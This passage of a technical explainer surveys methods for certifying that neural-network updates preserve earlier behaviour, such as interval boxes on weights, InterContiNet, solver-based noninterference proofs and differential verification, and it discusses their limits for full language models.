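Proving that an update preserves behaviour is harder for deeper networks, because the permitted change to each weight has to shrink as layers are added. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ten weights in sequence, each equal to 1, and the input is 1. If each weight may range from 0.9 to 1.1, the output can be anywhere from 0.9¹⁰ to 1.1¹⁰, or 0.35 to 2.59. To keep the output between 0.9 and 1.1, the developer could let each weight move by only about 1%. With 32 weights in sequence, the number of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a 10% range for each would allow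 outputs from 0.03 to 21.

Those limits are exact, but the computed ones are usually wider. For speed, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its radius. If two numbers have centres a and b and radii r and s, their product lies within

ab ± (|a|s + r|b| + rs)

For two weights between 0.9 and 1.1, this gives a range of 0.79 to 1.21, although their product is never below 0.81. After ten multiplications the formula gives −0.59 to 2.59, so it cannot prove that the output stays positive.

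Averaging over examples loosens the bound further. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal score is positive, and two harmful requests have scores of 0.1 + w and 0.1 − w, where w can range from −0.2 to 0.2. The model can fail to refuse either request, but no single value of w makes it fail on both, so the true worst-case failure rate is 50%. Interval bound propagation uses the worst w for each request separately, so it reports a failure rate of 100%.

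Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds loosen with depth and width. Changes in early layers pass through every later layer, so the certified boxes tend to leave the early layers the least room to change, and in a deep enough network those layers become effectively frozen.

### Searching for a useful region

To leave as much room for learning as possible, the search looks for the largest box that still meets the limit. It works with the quantity

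size of the box + λ (δ − worst-case average failure)

and alternates between two kinds of step. One moves the edges of the box to increase this quantity. The other increases the penalty λ while the box breaks the limit, and reduces it otherwise. In the toy model, the box can grow until each weight may fall by about 0.29, where the smallest product reaches 0.5. If it grows further, λ rises and pushes the edges back.

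The search uses the probability of the correct label as a stand-in for accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The search may also end slightly outside the limit. The method therefore ends by computing the real bound for the chosen box, and only this calculation counts as the certificate. Because the worst-case calculation covers the whole box for each example, one sample of examples supports a claim about every setting in the box, with the usual margin for sampling error, provided that the sample wasn't used to choose the box.

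The largest box is not always the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early. The search then widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving important weights almost fixed. The team therefore saves boxes during the search and picks one later, for example the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

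Knowing something about the next task helps much more. On handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% with an ordinary box and 39% when the team first fixed the 5% of weights that mattered most for the old task. Using examples from the second task to choose which 82.5% of weights to fix raised accuracy to 73%. The results varied widely between runs. Using these examples does not weaken the guarantee, because the certificate still covers every setting in the box.

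### Tests of certified regions

The most complete test used Split-MNIST, which divides images of the ten digits into five pairs that a network learns in turn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. After each pair, they computed a new box and kept only its overlap with the earlier ones, so the guarantees for the earlier pairs still held. Average accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods that offer no guarantee. Learning two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, while ordinary training took 16 seconds.

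Results improved further when the developer kept 200 examples of each earlier task and used them to recompute the box around the latest weights. This weakens the statistical claim, because a sample of 200 has a margin of about 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

For Split-CIFAR10, which uses photographs of animals and vehicles, the team trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, then froze everything except the final classifier and certified only that classifier. When the network had to separate animals from vehicles across all tasks, it was consistently more accurate than the standard methods. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods actually achieved, which is normal for a worst-case limit.

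In the language tests, the team also certified a single layer. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, from five frozen models and trained a linear classifier on them to detect hate speech. They certified a box for this classifier and then updated the classifier on five other hate-speech datasets. The updates sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new data, but the guarantees for the original dataset were well above trivial. Sentiment classifiers trained first on English reviews and then updated on other languages gave similar results.

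These classifiers resemble a content filter more than a chat model. A company could use the method to keep retraining a small filter while guaranteeing a minimum average accuracy on the old kind of data. The company could not use the method to teach a chat model to write code, because the guarantee assumes that the underlying language model never changes.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which confines the weights to a box by giving each one a centre and a radius. For each task, it first trains the centres. It then starts with the widest radii that fit inside the previous task's box and shrinks them until even the worst weights in the new box perform well enough. Each box lies inside the previous one, so the guarantees for earlier tasks still hold.

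In one example, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and the team required it to keep at least 95% of that accuracy in the worst case. This guaranteed that accuracy on the task's training examples would not fall below about 90.5%, but the guarantee includes no margin for new examples. The table shows average accuracy on Split-MNIST after training on all five digit pairs. In the easiest version, the network is told which pair each image comes from.

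| Accuracy (%) | Pair known | Pair unknown, two labels | Pair unknown, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| Best method without a guarantee | 97.0 | 84.4 | 49.4 |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

InterContiNet was the best of the sequential methods when the network was given the pair of digits to choose between, and it was never far behind the others in other settings. But all the sequential methods did badly when the network had to choose among all ten digits. The requirement limits how much a network forgets, but a network can satisfy it while learning little.

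Wołczyk and colleagues list further limits. The method cannot handle batch normalisation, a common component that depends on running averages of a network's activations, because nobody can predict how those averages will change. Over a long series of tasks or in a very deep network, the box could shrink until the network can no longer learn. This had not happened after 20 tasks built from CIFAR-100, a larger set of photographs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found InterContiNet's boxes much more prone to collapse than their own, and slower to compute. They attribute part of the difference to InterContiNet's aim of finding a valid region rather than the largest one.

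### Certifying a finished edit

Uddin and colleagues take a network that has already been edited, for example by deleting a few units to remove a skill, and prove that it lacks one skill and keeps another on every input in a region. Their program needs only the finished weights, so the same kind of proof could apply to a fine-tuned network. For a capability update, the useful part is the proof that the network keeps its old behaviour.

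The exact version of the method uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations and inequalities can all hold at once. To prove that a skill survives, the team uses the solver to search the region for an input on which the skill fails. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the claim is proved for the whole region. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample. Each ReLU unit adds two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is zero. Twenty units that could be in either state allow about a million combinations.

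To test for noninterference, the team gives the solver two copies of the edited network. The inputs to the two copies differ only in one forbidden feature, such as the content of a quotation. The solver then looks for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than κ. The team repeats the search with different values of κ to find the certified influence, which is the largest change in the output that the forbidden feature can cause. An influence of zero means that the output does not depend on the feature. This condition is the two-run form of Goguen and Meseguer's definition, with the forbidden feature in place of Alice's commands.

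In a small transformer, an edit reduced the certified influence to exactly zero. In a toy network with well-separated skills, the influence fell from 22 to less than 0.001. In another toy network whose skills shared units, the edit provably removed the skill, but the influence fell only from 63 to 10. The output stayed below the threshold that counts as having the skill but still depended strongly on the forbidden feature. Similarly, a proof that an updated model still refuses every prompt in S would not show that the capability data had no effect on its responses to those prompts.

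Exact solving quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. With a limit of five minutes per query, the solver could handle a one-head transformer with six tokens and an internal width of 8, even with small disturbances to the embeddings. At a width of 12, it ran out of time. With a width of 16, two heads and eight tokens, it failed even without disturbances.

For a larger transformer, the team used CROWN, a form of bound propagation that tracks how each bound depends on the input. CROWN never certifies a false claim but may fail to certify a true one. The table shows the certified radius, which is how far the region can expand before the proof fails.

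| Network | Method | Radius, skill removed | Radius, other skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, 16 hidden units | Exact | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer, width 8, two heads | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, width 64, two layers | CROWN | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The last entry gives two radii because the kept skill involves two claims. Attacks on the standard transformer broke these claims only at distances of 0.05 and 0.1, so the true radii could be several times larger than the certified ones. In the simplified transformer, the skill that survived had a radius of 0.0344 before the edit and lost almost two thirds of its margin afterwards.

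Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make two-run proofs scale in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their program checks whether similar inputs to a network always give similar outputs by bounding the difference between corresponding units in the two runs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem according to whether one of those differences is positive or negative. It solved more of the 817 test problems than earlier approaches did, but these involved small networks for tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions and recognising digits or traffic signs.

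### Comparing two versions of a network

A developer who has both the old and the new weights can ask more directly how far their outputs differ. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, study this for compressed networks and include fine-tuning among the changes that their definition covers. The strict requirement is

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

where f is the old network and f′ the new one. This is the bounded-change version of noninterference for one finished update, with a network's numerical output in place of response probabilities.

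Bounding the two networks separately gives poor results. Suppose the old network multiplies its input by 1 and the new one by 1.01, and the input lies between 0 and 1. The outputs then lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 1.01, which on their own would allow a difference of up to 1.01. Following the difference directly gives −0.01x, which is never larger than 0.01 in size. For a layer with old weights W and new weights W′, the rule is

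new difference = (W − W′)h + W′(h − h′)

where h and h′ are what the layer receives in the old and new networks. The bounds stay tight when an update changes the weights only a little.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN. Their program was typically over 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. They also proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

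Speed is not the only obstacle, because the two networks often do disagree somewhere. Teuber and colleagues point out that pruning changes a network's behaviour, so that a proof of identical labels over a large region is usually impossible. They therefore require agreement only where the old network gives its chosen label a probability of at least δ. This implies that the label's score beats every other score by at least

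ln( δ / (1 − δ) )

or about 4.6 when δ is 0.99. With this weaker requirement, their program certified over four times as many cases as the general-purpose verifier. A developer could ask for something similar with refusals, requiring the new model to refuse whenever the old one was at least 99% sure, and leaving borderline requests free to change.

Li and colleagues relax the requirement differently, by letting a small share of inputs violate it. Their largest network classified photographs and had five layers of 2,048 units, or about 23 million weights. After pruning 5% of the network, they let 30 pixels of an image vary. The worst-case method certified changes of up to 0.31 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing 0.01% of inputs to fail raised this limit to 0.37. Tolerating such failures may suit a camera with random noise, but not a system that faces attackers.

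### What each proof covers

None of these methods covers both every dataset and every prompt in the safety domain, as noninterference for a model update requires.

| Proof | Datasets | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Every dataset | Every setting in a box | Average over a distribution |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Every dataset | Every setting in a box | Average over earlier training examples |
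| Uddin and colleagues | Not covered | One edited network | Every input in a region |
| Teuber and colleagues | Not covered | One old and one new network | Every input in a region, or those where the old network is confident |
| Li and colleagues | Not covered | One old and one new network | A chosen share of a region |

A developer could combine the two approaches. If the safety domain is a list of 500 prompts, the search can set a limit on the worst prompt instead of on the average. Certifying a box would then take 500 interval calculations, each taking about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. If the domain is a continuous region, the method can start with an interval for the input as well as for each weight, which loosens the bounds further. In the chain of ten weights, an input between 0.9 and 1.1 acts as an eleventh factor and widens the output range to 0.31–2.85.

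One could also try to prove that the capability data does not affect training itself, by comparing two training runs as the solver compares two copies of a network. That proof would have to cover every gradient step for every possible dataset, which clamping the finished weights makes unnecessary.

### The distance to a full language model

The largest transformer in these proofs has two layers and a width of 64, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. More computing power would help with the number of calculations, but interval bounds would still widen with every layer. Exact solvers for linear arithmetic also cannot represent some operations in standard transformers, such as the exponentials in attention.

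The proof for the standard transformer also covers only small disturbances to the embeddings, but users type whole tokens. Uddin and colleagues found that the smallest single-token change moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt a user could type. The exact proof for the simplified transformer covers every possible sequence of tokens, but only six tokens at a time.

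Responses are also longer than labels, so a proof would have to cover whole responses, including every wording of a refusal, rather than single tokens. It would also need a definition of harm that a computer can apply. Real misuse has no such definition, unlike the skills in the experiments, one of which was noticing whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks.

Finally, these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For their toy networks, Uddin and colleagues put the rounding error at about 10⁻¹³ and proved the main claims with a margin larger than that. Language models usually run at much lower numerical precision, so proofs about them would need a far larger margin.

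Proofs based on a model's structure, such as the one for progressive networks, avoid most of these limits and do not get harder as the number of weights grows. A developer could rely on structure to protect the chat model and use interval methods only for a small part that has to keep changing, such as the classifier that assigns each prompt to a column. None of these studies has tested that combination.
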